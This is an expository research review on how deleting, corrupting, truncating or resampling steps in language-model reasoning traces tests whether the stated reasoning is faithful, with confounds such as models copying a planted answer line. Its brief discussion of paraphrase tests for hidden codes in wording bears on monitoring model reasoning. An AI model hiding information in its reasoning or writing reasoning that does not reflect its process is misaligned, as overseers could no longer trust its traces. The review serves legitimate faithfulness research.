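# Validity threats in counterfactual edits to reasoning and tool-use traces

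## What editing a trace is meant to show

Large language models usually write out some reasoning before they answer a question. To test whether the answer depends on that reasoning, researchers often delete a step, put an error into it, or replace it, then let the model finish and compare the answers. A changed answer suggests that the step mattered, but the change can also come from the editing itself.

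Suppose someone asks a model for 48 + 76 + 39. It writes that 48 + 76 is 124 and that 124 + 39 is 163. Then it writes "let me check" and adds the numbers in another order, finding that 39 + 76 is 115 and 115 + 48 is 163. It answers 163. The text between the question and the final answer is the *trace*, which many papers call the "chain of thought". For an agent, meaning a model that can call tools such as a calculator or a search engine, the trace includes the calls and their results. The passage that begins "let me check" is a *verification step*, which is a sentence, passage or tool call that appears to check a result the model has already reached. Real traces look much like this one. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) includes one in which a small DeepSeek model divides 400 by 16, gets 25, writes "let me double-check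 that division" and divides again.

The trace doesn't show whether the check affected the answer. The model may have used the second calculation, in which case a mismatch would have made it look for the error. Or the first calculation may have already settled the answer as 163, and the model may have added the check because worked solutions in its training data tend to contain checks. The text would be the same either way. The check does come before the answer, but as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reasoning that precedes an answer didn't necessarily cause it.

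Readers also seem to be bad at guessing which steps matter. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which steps in a reasoning text had influenced later ones. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% by chance. When Nikankin and colleagues had a strong language model sort steps into removable and non-removable, it was right at most 60% of the time on this two-way choice. Both studies took their correct answers from interventions on traces, so these scores are only as reliable as the interventions.

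In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) consider a trace that researchers only display to be weak evidence about how a model reached its answer. The alternative they describe is to edit the trace. If the model depends on a step, changing that step in a way that ought to affect the solution should change the output predictably.

### Prefixes, continuations and temperature

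To edit a trace, a researcher picks a point in it and keeps the text up to that point, which is called the *prefix*. The researcher then puts the prefix, altered or not, back into the model's own turn, and the model continues from there. Text that someone other than the model places in the model's turn is called a *prefill*. Each completion the model produces from a prefix is a *continuation*, or rollout. An *answer flip* occurs when two runs, usually one with an edit and one without, end in different final answers.

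The model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and a random draw then picks one. The draw depends on the *sampling temperature* T, with a token of score z getting a probability proportional to exp(z/T). When T is close to zero, the draw almost always picks the top-scoring token, and raising T makes the other tokens more likely. Lanham and colleagues sampled at 0.8, and most work in this area uses a similar temperature, so asking the same question twice can produce two different traces and sometimes two different answers. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole approach on the fact that a prompt gives rise to a distribution over traces, and any one trace is a single draw from it.

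### The four tests of 2023

Much of current practice goes back to Lanham and colleagues, almost all of them at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether written reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction. They mainly studied an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, including school science, algebra word problems and logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam. They sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged about four sentences, far shorter than those of today's reasoning models. After each trace, the researchers used a fixed prompt to ask for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability of each option. They then made four kinds of edit, each to test a particular suspicion.

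In *early answering*, researchers cut the trace after zero sentences, then one, then two, and so on, and asked the model for its answer each time. They were testing for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its conclusion is already determined. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the full trace, the remaining sentences look post-hoc.

Lanham and colleagues also tested the same suspicion with *added mistakes*. A second language model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there to an answer. They took a changed answer to mean that the model was probably not ignoring its reasoning.

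*Paraphrase* tested for a hidden code, in which punctuation or word choice carries information that helps the model but that no human reader would notice. A language model without access to the question reworded the opening sentences, and the model under test finished the trace. The ending was not reworded because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, so the model under test could have copied it. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the tasks, which the researchers took as evidence against a code in the wording.

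The *filler text* condition replaced the entire trace with strings of dots. Reasoning might help only because more text, whatever its content, gives a model more computation before it answers. The dots did not improve accuracy, and Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone does not explain why reasoning helps.

The opening figure of *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* applies all four edits to one calculation, 5! = 120. Early answering cuts the reasoning off after "5! = 1x2x3x4x5", before any product is calculated. The added mistake changes the product to 100, and the hypothetical model answers 100. The paraphrase replaces each multiplication sign with "times", and the answer stays at 120. The filler edit replaces the reasoning with rows of dots.

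The expected result depends on the test. According to *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), a faithful trace should lead to a different answer after corruption and to the same answer after paraphrase. Lanham and colleagues could not observe the model's real reasoning independently, so they had nothing to check the tests against. They therefore offered each test only as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

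The tests are still in use, though not always with that caution. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (October 2026) runs all four in a comparison across languages. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) also uses them and calls them proxies for faithfulness. These newer papers mostly measure how far the answer's probability or score moves, whereas the 2023 tests checked whether the answer flipped or accuracy fell. The newer scoring is an improvement because a large fall in probability, such as from 0.95 to 0.55, may not flip the answer, while a small one, such as from 0.51 to 0.49, can.

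### The quantity wanted

The aim is to compare the model's final answers with and without a given step. The question and prefix stay fixed, and the model finishes many times under each condition, all else equal. The effect of the step is the difference between the two distributions of answers.

Say that 97 of 100 continuations answer 163 when the check is there, and 91 of 100 when it is not. The check is then worth about six percentage points. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, write this as an average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of experiments:

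effect = Pr(answer = 163 | do(step present)) − Pr(answer = 163 | do(step absent))

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition rather than observing which traces happen to contain a check. Otherwise, if a model checks more often on harder problems, checking might correlate with wrong answers without causing them. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole distributions using Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over answers a of p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)], which is zero when the two distributions agree. Unlike the simple difference, it also detects a shift from one wrong answer to another.

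Comparing one edited trace with one original gives a single sample from each side, which is very little evidence. The comparison also relies heavily on "all else equal", which is hard to interpret because it is not obvious what a trace without the step would be.

### What "without the step" can mean

Here are five ways to take the check out of the example.

| What the researcher does | What the model reads after the first calculation | What the result bears on |
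|---|---|---|
| Deletes the check, keeps the rest | "So the answer is 163" | Whether the check is necessary given everything else |
| Replaces it | An unrelated fact in the same style | Whether the content of the check matters, as opposed to some text being there |
| Corrupts it | A check that comes to 173 | Whether the model reacts to a check with another outcome |
| Cuts the trace before it | A request for the final answer | Whether the working so far is enough |
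| Goes back and samples again | Some other sentence of the model's own | What the model answers when it happens not to check |

These tests can disagree without any of them being wrong. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) distinguishes deletion, which tests whether a specific step is necessary, from cutting short, which tests whether some prefix is sufficient. In the example, the first calculation may well be sufficient by itself, but it may also be unnecessary because the check repeats the whole sum.

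Corruption is the reading most likely to mislead about verification. A check altered to give 173 is still a check, so a model that takes it seriously should notice the conflict with 163, recompute, and quite possibly return to 163. A simple count of changed answers can't distinguish that model from one that never used the check.

The researcher also has to decide what to do with the text after the edit. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) compute three scores for each step in *LIFT*, a method for training models to rely more on their working. Each score is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer, log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′), where q is the question, r the original trace and r′ the altered one. For the main score, they replace the step with an irrelevant fact and have the model regenerate everything after it. For the "static" score, they make the same replacement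 but keep the later steps unchanged. For the third, they remove the step and everything after it. Regenerating the later steps measures the step's total effect, including its effect through those steps, whereas keeping them fixed measures only its direct effect. If the last step computes the answer, the static score for earlier steps will be close to zero however much the model relied on them when it wrote that last step. Removing the step and everything after it avoids artificial text, but the resulting score also includes the effect of losing the later steps.

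The same choices arise with agents. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step with a thought that contradicts it and reruns the agent from that point. Nwadike and colleagues list altering a tool result as a possible edit. A researcher could also remove the tool call, or keep the call and hide its result, and each would be a different experiment.

The edits in the table also differ in whether they are what Macar and colleagues call *on-policy*, meaning that the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what came before it. Other edits are *off-policy*, such as inserting a sentence that a researcher wrote by hand or took from another context. Resampling gives on-policy text by construction, but replacement and corruption often do not. Deletion can also be off-policy, because the model might never have gone straight from one remaining sentence to the next, even though it wrote them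 all. Nikankin and colleagues quantify this with a score they call attainability, which is based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The full original trace scores 1, the correct answer with no working scores 0, and a trace with steps missing usually scores in between.

### Reading a flip, and reading no flip

If the researcher deletes the check from the 48 + 76 + 39 trace and the answer changes to 153, the check may have mattered, but there are other possible explanations. The deletion may have made the text odd enough to cause an error. If the researcher interrupted the trace and appended a cue such as "the final answer is", the model may have given a number it would not have reached on its own. The scoring rule may have extracted the wrong number from the output. The change may also be due to chance, since answers vary between unedited runs.

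If the answer stays at 163 after the edit, the check may have had no effect on it. The model may also have ignored an off-policy replacement because it was plainly out of place, or written a new check a few lines later. A scoring rule that records only the final answer will miss any drop in the model's confidence.

Redundancy is a particular problem here. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) argues that if a model has k independent routes that are each sufficient to reach an answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them. A successful check is a second route by design. If it is deleted, the first calculation still gives 163, so the check can look useless because it agreed with what it was checking. Zhao and colleagues try to address this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small random errors in those steps' numbers, to see whether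 the step can lead the model to the right answer when its support is weaker.

The choice of traces can determine the result before any editing. A check can catch an error only if there is one, and correct solutions contain few errors that still need catching. Nikankin and colleagues keep only traces that reach the right answer, and they analyse each one only up to the point where the working is enough to give that answer. This is sensible for their question, but it discards most verification before the test begins, so a low count of important steps in their data does not show whether checking matters.

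## Corrupted solutions that end by stating the answer

How a trace ends can also determine the result. Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 163". Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, argues that corrupting such solutions mostly reveals where that line is.

In the usual corruption test, a researcher gives a model a question and a finished, correct solution, then asks for the answer. The researcher then puts errors into the first, middle or last third of the solution, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how far accuracy falls in each case. Garcia's version swaps arithmetic operators, adds one to numbers and exchanges words like "plus" and "minus". Researchers usually infer that the model's computation depends most on the third where corruption lowers accuracy the most.

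This kind of corruption changes a stated answer as it would any other number. In the 48 + 76 + 39 example, it would change "the answer is 163" to "the answer is 164". Accuracy could then fall simply because the model repeats 164, whether or not it used the preceding steps.

### Removing one sentence

Garcia ran the test on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, with Qwen 2.5-3B, an open model of about 3 billion parameters. With intact solutions, the model answered 97% of problems correctly. Errors in the first or middle third barely changed accuracy (98% and 97%), but errors in the last third cut it to 21%. Taken alone, that looks like good evidence that the model's answer depends mainly on the final reasoning steps.

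Garcia then removed only the sentence that stated the answer and repeated the test. Accuracy started at 96%, and corrupting the last third now lowered it by 4 points. Corrupting the middle third now had the largest effect, a drop of about 6 points. Garcia describes this as a comparison on 300 matched problems, though the accuracies reported for the original format come from a set of 100. The gap between the two formats is far too wide for this mismatch to matter much.

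The same thing happened on 150 commonsense questions with answers in words. Corrupting the last step, which stated the answer, lowered accuracy from 82% to 29%, while corrupting the step before it had no measurable effect.

Removing the answer line means ending the solution with other text, which can also affect the model's answers. Garcia first replaced it with the filler "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." With that ending, the larger model, Qwen 2.5-7B, put a stray minus sign on 94 of 100 answers. With a blander filler, its accuracy was 27%, compared with 61% with the answer line. For this model, Garcia therefore limits the comparison to the 76 problems it solved in both formats. On those, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 points without it.

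Another experiment varied the working and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each condition. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 100% when both were right, 95% when only the working was wrong, 40% when only the answer line was wrong, and 2% when both were wrong. These results support Garcia's conclusion that the answer line matters far more than the working. But correct working still helps when the answer line is wrong, raising accuracy from 2% to 40% in Qwen 2.5-3B and from 5% to 35% in the newer Qwen3-8B.

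### Correct working, wrong answer

Garcia tested ten models on correct working paired with a wrong stated answer. A model that relies on the working should still give the correct answer.

| Model | Correct, question only | Correct, intact solution | Correct, wrong answer line | Gave the stated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 6% | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 8% | 33% | 0% | 47% |
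| Qwen 2.5-7B | 5% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1% | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0% | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.5% | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 27% | 100% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 30% | 96% | 94% | 1% |

Inability to follow the steps doesn't explain this. Qwen 2.5-7B got 99% right when there was no answer line, if the scoring ignores stray minus signs. It got none right with a wrong answer line, under either scoring rule.

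The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B repeated it 2% of the time, compared with 59% when the same test put it at the end of the working. Liu (2026) proposes in *The Readout Shortcut* that models of 1 to 3 billion parameters copy whatever number comes last before the answer. Even when those models answered wrongly, the answer matched the last number in the working 95–96% of the time. Number copying can't explain all of the effect, though, since Qwen 2.5-3B also gave the planted wrong answer on 76% of the commonsense questions.

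The effect clearly weakens in larger models, but the table makes the decline look steeper than it is because some models were given a more forceful wording of the wrong answer than others. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer 100% of the time with the forceful wording and 59% with the plainer one, and the 32B model was given only the plainer one. With the plainer wording, the rate within the Qwen 2.5 family falls from 59% to 6% to 1% as model size increases. Qwen3-14B, which was given the forceful wording, still gave the wrong answer on nearly half the problems.

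Models of the same size can also differ in how often they follow a stated wrong conclusion. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) added an unsupported wrong conclusion to the reasoning that two 32B models read before answering. The models share a base model but had different further training. On factual questions from the MMLU benchmark, R1-Distill-32B followed the wrong conclusion 74% of the time and QwQ 10%. On GPQA, a set of much harder science questions, both followed it about 17% of the time.

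There is also a little evidence from larger models. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, changed one digit in the results within a trace and pasted the trace into the prompt as the model's "previous thought". The scores indicated that DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than any model in the table, adopted the altered digit, while OpenAI's o3-mini resisted it. The test used six word problems, so it can show that a large model can make this error but not how common the error is.

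Garcia also makes the stronger claim that the format effect, the extra sensitivity to the last third that comes with an answer line, has vanished at 32B. This claim is less well supported, because Garcia reports the 32B test by thirds only on solutions without an answer line, where smaller models also show little sensitivity to the last third. At 14B, where results for both formats are available, corrupting the last third caused a 17-point drop with the answer line and a 2-point drop without it.

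### Solutions whose early steps matter most

Garcia also wrote 60 synthetic problems whose solutions don't end with the answer. The early steps name the quantities in the question, and the later steps calculate with those names. Corrupting the first third of these solutions lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the middle third lowered it only to 72% and the last third to 70%. The model scored 23% from the question alone, well above 3%, so it was probably using the false values rather than ignoring them.

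Garcia argues that this reversal shows sensitivity follows the location of the answer text. That seems a stretch, because the first third of these solutions contains values that everything later relies on, but not the answer. A more natural reading is that accuracy falls most when the corrupted text held something the model couldn't easily get elsewhere. The answer line makes the earlier steps dispensable on GSM8K, but nothing in the synthetic problems makes them dispensable.

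The synthetic problems also differ from GSM8K in difficulty and style, so comparing results within the synthetic set is more informative. When Garcia added a line stating the correct answer to the same solutions, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 17% to 57%. When the line stated a wrong answer, the model's accuracy was zero, and it repeated the wrong answer 62% of the time.

### Writing a solution and reading one

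A model that copies the answer from the last line of a finished solution may still need the intermediate steps when it writes its own. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write solutions to 200 problems and interrupted it after each step to ask for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% with the whole solution. Interrupting a model may itself lower its score, but the gradual rise suggests that the answer wasn't settled at the start. Garcia distinguishes between computing an answer while generating text and reading an answer off existing text, and the corruption test on finished solutions measures the second.

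Garcia took 147 correct solutions that Qwen 2.5-3B had written, put a wrong answer line at the end of each, and gave them back to the model. It repeated the wrong answer 69% of the time, close to the 63% for benchmark solutions, so who wrote the text does not by itself explain the repetition.

The distinction also limits what the finding means for earlier work. Garcia presents the GSM8K experiment as a re-analysis of the protocol of Lanham and colleagues, but in their test the model wrote the rest of the reasoning after the added mistake, including the conclusion. In one of their examples, the correct working takes 24% of 30%. The altered sentence takes 20% of 30% instead, and the model continues to 6%. That isn't among the multiple-choice options, and the model picks 4.67%. The model generated that conclusion itself, so it wasn't copying an answer line that a researcher had corrupted. Garcia's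 objection applies more to their early-answering test, because cutting off the last sentence usually removes the stated answer along with any reasoning in that sentence.

### When the model doesn't need the trace

If corrupting the trace changes nothing, a researcher still has to check whether the model needed any reasoning before concluding that it ignores its reasoning. The *question-only control* gives the model the question without the trace and compares accuracy. If the model does about as well, its robustness to corruption doesn't show whether it uses the trace. Garcia found this on a first set of easy arithmetic problems, where models could answer a large share from the question alone.

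In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, a model scored 96% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, both with and without written reasoning. Unsurprisingly, cutting the reasoning short changed its answer less than 10% of the time. On GSM8K, by contrast, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 6% without a solution and 97% with one, so the solution clearly contributed to its answers.

However, the 6% from the question-only control measures only what the model can answer without writing anything out. When Garcia let the same model write its own solutions, it solved 49% of the problems in one run and 56% in another. So a model that fails the question-only test can still solve the problem from scratch if the experiment gives it room to write. A fair control would give it the same room to write in both conditions.

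Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step, cut the solution off right after it and made the model continue, so no later answer line was left to copy. Google's open model Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, but 40.9% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. Differences in the type of error explain little of this gap, since numerical errors in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time.

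Jia and Mu take the low GSM8K figure to mean that the written reasoning is decorative on easy tasks. But the model can see the question throughout and could solve 86.5% of these problems anyway, so it may have read the corrupted step and worked around it. The final answer doesn't show whether the model did this or never used the correct step in the first place.

### Three prerequisites and their limits

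Garcia proposes that every corruption study do three things before drawing conclusions about position: run the question-only control, record where the solutions state their answers, and corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. Rerunning the test without the answer line, the step that revealed the problem, appears only in the advice on applying these three, although it is probably the most useful control for benchmarks like GSM8K.

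Some researchers keep the answer out of their edits. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses a paraphrasing prompt with an instruction to stop before the final answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) generates flawed traces with a prompt requesting text that ends right after the wrong calculation.

The evidence for the confound comes from open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the solutions they read nearly always came from a benchmark. Garcia also used greedy decoding (temperature zero), which produces one answer per problem, so shifts in probability too small to change that answer go undetected.

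One result from Qwen3-8B also fits the argument badly. In a "thinking" mode that lets it reason before it answers, the model scored 100% on standard GSM8K solutions whichever third Garcia corrupted. Without the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered its score by 2.7 points. Garcia counts this as support, but the model was slightly more sensitive to corruption without the line, the reverse of the pattern in the smaller models. Models that reason at length before answering may largely escape the problem, though the 73% for Qwen3-8B in the conflicting-answer test is a reason not to assume so.

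### A check that restates the answer

A verification step often ends by repeating the result, so it also states the answer near the end of the trace. In the running example, the check finishes with "115 + 48 is 163". Suppose a researcher changes 163 to 173 in the check and a small model answers 173. A bare "The answer is 173" in the same place might have had the same effect, so this edit alone doesn't show that the model relied on the verification.

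Deleting the check has the same redundancy problem. The line "124 + 39 is 163" remains, so the model can still copy the answer from it.

Garcia's experiment with separate working and answer lines suggests a way to distinguish copying the stated answer from using the working. The researcher can put errors in the check's sums but leave the final 163, and in a separate edit keep the sums but change the final number to 173. If the model's answer matches the last number both times, the experiment has mostly measured copying. The first calculation also states 163, so a model that ignores a corrupted check may be copying from there.

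## Forcing an answer midway and reading it off the output

To keep a later answer line out of the test, a researcher can cut the trace at a chosen sentence before that line, close the model's thinking section if it has one, and append a cue such as "Therefore, the final answer is", often with an opening bracket for the model to fill. The model's continuation is called a *forced answer*. In the running example, a cut after "48 + 76 is 124" might produce 163 if the model can add 39 without writing the sum out, or 124 if it just repeats the last number.

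Forcing an answer takes only a few dozen tokens, while a reasoning model may need thousands to finish. Cutting the trace short also avoids artificial text. Swaroop and colleagues point out that an unnatural or inconsistent replacement step can distort both the later steps and the answer, so they report their truncation score as a check on their main score.

The two scores are on very different scales. For the baseline Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, replacing a step and regenerating the rest lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 0.58 on average, while cutting the trace before the step lowered it by 3.47. These drops correspond to dividing the answer's probability by roughly 1.8 and 32. The larger drop includes the effect of losing all the later steps, so it doesn't show that truncation is the more sensitive test of a step.

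Truncation also introduces off-policy text, though at the end of the trace rather than in the middle, because the model would not have stopped at the cut or written the cue. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested truncation without a cue. They cut a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's traces on competition maths problems at 160 points, closed the thinking section, and let the model write up to 220 more tokens. In 69.4% of cases the model gave no boxed answer and tended to resume reasoning. In the remaining 49 or so cases, its answer matched the forced answer 81.6% of the time.

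Zhou and colleagues conclude that the cue matters little. That seems too generous, because their comparison covers only the points where the model would have answered anyway. They concede in an appendix that the comparison does not bound the error at the other points, which are the majority.

### Two ways to score a sentence

The most detailed comparison of forced answers with full continuations comes from Bogdan and colleagues. They took ten competition problems from the MATH dataset that DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect trace, for a total of 20 traces averaging 144 sentences. They scored each sentence in two ways.

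*Forced-answer importance* is computed by interrupting the model at each sentence, appending the cue, and sampling 100 answers. A sentence's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers forced just before and just after it.

For *counterfactual importance*, they let the model finish. They sampled 100 continuations that kept sentence Sᵢ, and another 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence Tᵢ in its place and carried on from there. The score is

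importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where A is the final answer with Sᵢ kept and A′ the final answer after resampling. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ restricts the comparison to new sentences that differ in meaning from the old one. If the model simply writes the same thing again, the comparison says nothing about what happens without it. To judge the difference, the researchers converted both sentences to vectors with an embedding model and required a cosine similarity below 0.8, the median in their data.

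Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, but planning sentences and sentences expressing doubt or backtracking had higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern for counterfactual importance.

One of their problems makes the reason fairly clear. The model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. It starts to recheck this answer in sentence 12 and to convert the number to decimal in sentence 13. It gets 419,430 about twenty sentences later and only then works out the correct answer, 19.

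Resampling shows a steep rise in eventual accuracy at sentence 13. Forcing an answer there doesn't show this rise, because nothing in the text so far points to 19. A plan changes where the trace will go, but a forced answer can reflect only what the model can work out immediately from the existing text. Calculations score well under forcing because they add numbers the model can use immediately. They score lower under resampling because the plan has usually determined which calculation comes next, so if the model doesn't write it in one sentence, it will probably write it in another.

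This also explains why forcing fails when the model needs a step that it always writes late. Suppose a planning sentence raises the chance of a correct final answer from 40% to 90%, but the model can't answer correctly until it has recalled a formula near the end. Forced accuracy is then zero both before and after the planning sentence, and if the distribution of wrong answers is also unchanged, the sentence scores zero. Forced accuracy jumps when the formula appears, so the formula gets all the credit, even though the model would have written it in nearly every continuation that followed the plan.

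Verification steps have the same problem. In the 48 + 76 + 39 trace, the forced answer is 163 both before and after the check, whatever the check contributed. If the first calculation had been wrong, the forced answer would improve during the check, but the improvement would be attributed to the sentence containing the corrected sum. The sentence "let me check" would score about zero, even though the sum would not have been corrected without it.

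Counterfactual importance also has weaknesses. If the model writes some version of the check in 97 of 100 resamples, only three continuations are left for estimating what happens without it. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten such continuations. Macar and colleagues later built on this resampling method to compare sentences inserted by hand with sentences the model writes itself.

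Bogdan and colleagues found that self-checking sentences had low counterfactual importance, and most such sentences also score low on Zhao and colleagues' True-Thinking Score. But Bogdan and colleagues analysed only the part of each trace before more than 98% of continuations agreed on the answer, so their data exclude checks made after the answer had settled. They also say they did not formally examine error correction, which is the main purpose of a check.

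Individual checks could still matter a good deal. In one incorrect trace, the model has to count how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. Late in the trace, it writes that it will check the hundreds place again "just to be thorough". That sentence raised the probability of the trace's closing answer statement by 0.41. The model had already counted the hundreds place correctly. Its mistake was in the units place, where it had counted 48 fours instead of 49, so the check seems to have helped commit the model to a wrong answer.

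### The same prefix with two cues

If a forced answer reflects a conclusion the model has already reached, the wording of the cue shouldn't make much difference. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this on two open reasoning models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and three sets of competition maths problems. They generated and stored each trace once, then used two differently worded cues to force answers from the same stored prefix at each of 46,360 positions, so only the cue could differ.

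The two cues produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Their accuracy across all positions differed by only 0.9 percentage points, so neither wording was simply worse, and a comparison of average accuracy alone would have missed the disagreement.

Editing experiments normally use the same cue in both arms, but this cancels out the effect of the cue's wording only if the forced answer is stable. If rewording the cue can change the answer, rewording a sentence a few lines earlier may change it too, whether or not that sentence mattered to the reasoning. A change in an answer forced early in a trace is therefore weak evidence about the edited step.

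Repeating the cue at later points doesn't fix this. Mo and colleagues studied early stopping, which saves computation by ending a trace once several forced answers in a row agree. Three consecutive forced answers agreed at some point in 679 of 684 traces, and in half of those they agreed within the first tenth of the trace. Those early answers were correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the traces ran to completion. On one problem, the model answered 37 ten times in a row but reached the correct answer, 46, when it was allowed to continue.

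The repeated readings aren't independent, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones. Ten identical answers show that the model fills the bracket with the same number each time, which may happen long before it reaches a conclusion. Two annotators labelled 134 cases in which the forced answers agreed on a wrong answer. The model had not converged on any answer in 56.7% of them, and had settled on the wrong one in only 24.6%. The other 18.7% were artifacts of the output format, such as an option letter given for a question with no options. These cases come from one model with a short token limit, where unfinished reasoning is especially common, so the proportions may not hold in other settings.

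### Stopping now compared with going on

Zhou and colleagues give names to the two things a researcher might measure at a given prefix. The *commitment*, π, is the probability that an answer forced now is correct. The *verdict*, Φ, is the probability that the model's eventual answer is correct if it keeps reasoning. They prove that the difference Φ − π equals the total change in π that further reasoning will bring on average. An edit can therefore have two effects:

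effect on the forced answer = π(edited) − π(unedited)

effect on the finished answer = Φ(edited) − Φ(unedited)

An edit can change the forced answer much more often than it changes the answer the model reaches if it continues. Zhou and colleagues chose 90 points in traces where the forced answer was already correct, and at each one inserted a sentence in which the model appears to find an error and announces a wrong answer. Answers forced straight after the insertion were correct 32.2% of the time, down from 100%, and 64.4% of them were the planted answer. When the model continued instead, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, against 94.4% without the insertion, and the confidence interval for that 0.8-point difference includes zero.

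Both figures are correct. The forced answer shows that the model will repeat a wrong number if it has to answer immediately, much like the copying that Garcia found with finished solutions. The continuation shows that the model nearly always recovers when it can keep reasoning. The continuation is the relevant test of whether a step matters to the model's answer in normal use. Someone who recorded only forced answers would have concluded that a fake correction usually overrides the model's reasoning.

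Without any insertion, the two measures agreed fairly well. Zhou and colleagues sampled four continuations from each of the 379 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model first gave a correct forced answer. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average, and at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the correct answer. This is compatible with the 27.5% and 85.2% that Mo and colleagues report, because the two studies select different points. Zhou and colleagues started only from correct forced answers, so further reasoning could only lower accuracy. Mo and colleagues also included wrong answers, which further reasoning tends to correct.

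Prefixes that all give a correct forced answer can still differ greatly in how often their continuations reach one. Zhou and colleagues took 12 prefixes from traces that ended in a wrong answer, and matched each to a prefix of equal difficulty, cut at the same point, from a trace that ended in a correct answer. The forced answer was correct at all 24 prefixes. They also generated eight new continuations from each prefix. These reached a correct answer in 48 of 96 cases for the prefixes from traces that had ended wrong, and in 94 of 96 for the others.

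Averages over many traces can also mislead when the set of traces changes. Researchers often plot forced-answer accuracy against position in the trace, using whichever traces are still running at each point. Easy problems finish early, so the later points on the curve come from harder ones. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy on this curve fell by 8.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the same traces rose by 8.5 points between checkpoints, but the change in which traces remained lowered the average by 16.8. An edit that makes traces longer or shorter will change which problems remain at each point, so researchers should compare edited and unedited runs problem by problem.

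### Where the trace sits when the model answers

When asking for the answer, the researcher also has to choose whether to put the trace in the model's own thinking section, as if the model had just written it, or in a new request from the user. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, compared the two placements using identical traces.

The study used questions from the HotpotQA and MuSiQue benchmarks that require facts from more than one paragraph. For each question, the researchers made a second version of the supporting text that led to a different answer, for example by changing Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. The model wrote a trace from one version, then had to answer the question given that trace and the other version. Its answer showed whether it had followed the trace or the current text. In a separate test, the researchers removed the trace in cases where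 the trace and text agreed, and measured the loss of accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy gained from the trace: own thinking / new request | Followed the current text in a conflict: own thinking / new request |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 4.7 / 4.7 points | 24.0% / 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 5.2 / 8.3 points | 13.6% / 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 6.6 / 3.7 points | 14.1% / 60.1% |
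| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 13.7 / 11.1 points | 11.8% / 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 14.4 / 19.0 points | 9.5% / 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 14.1 / 9.6 points | 10.7% / 40.7% |

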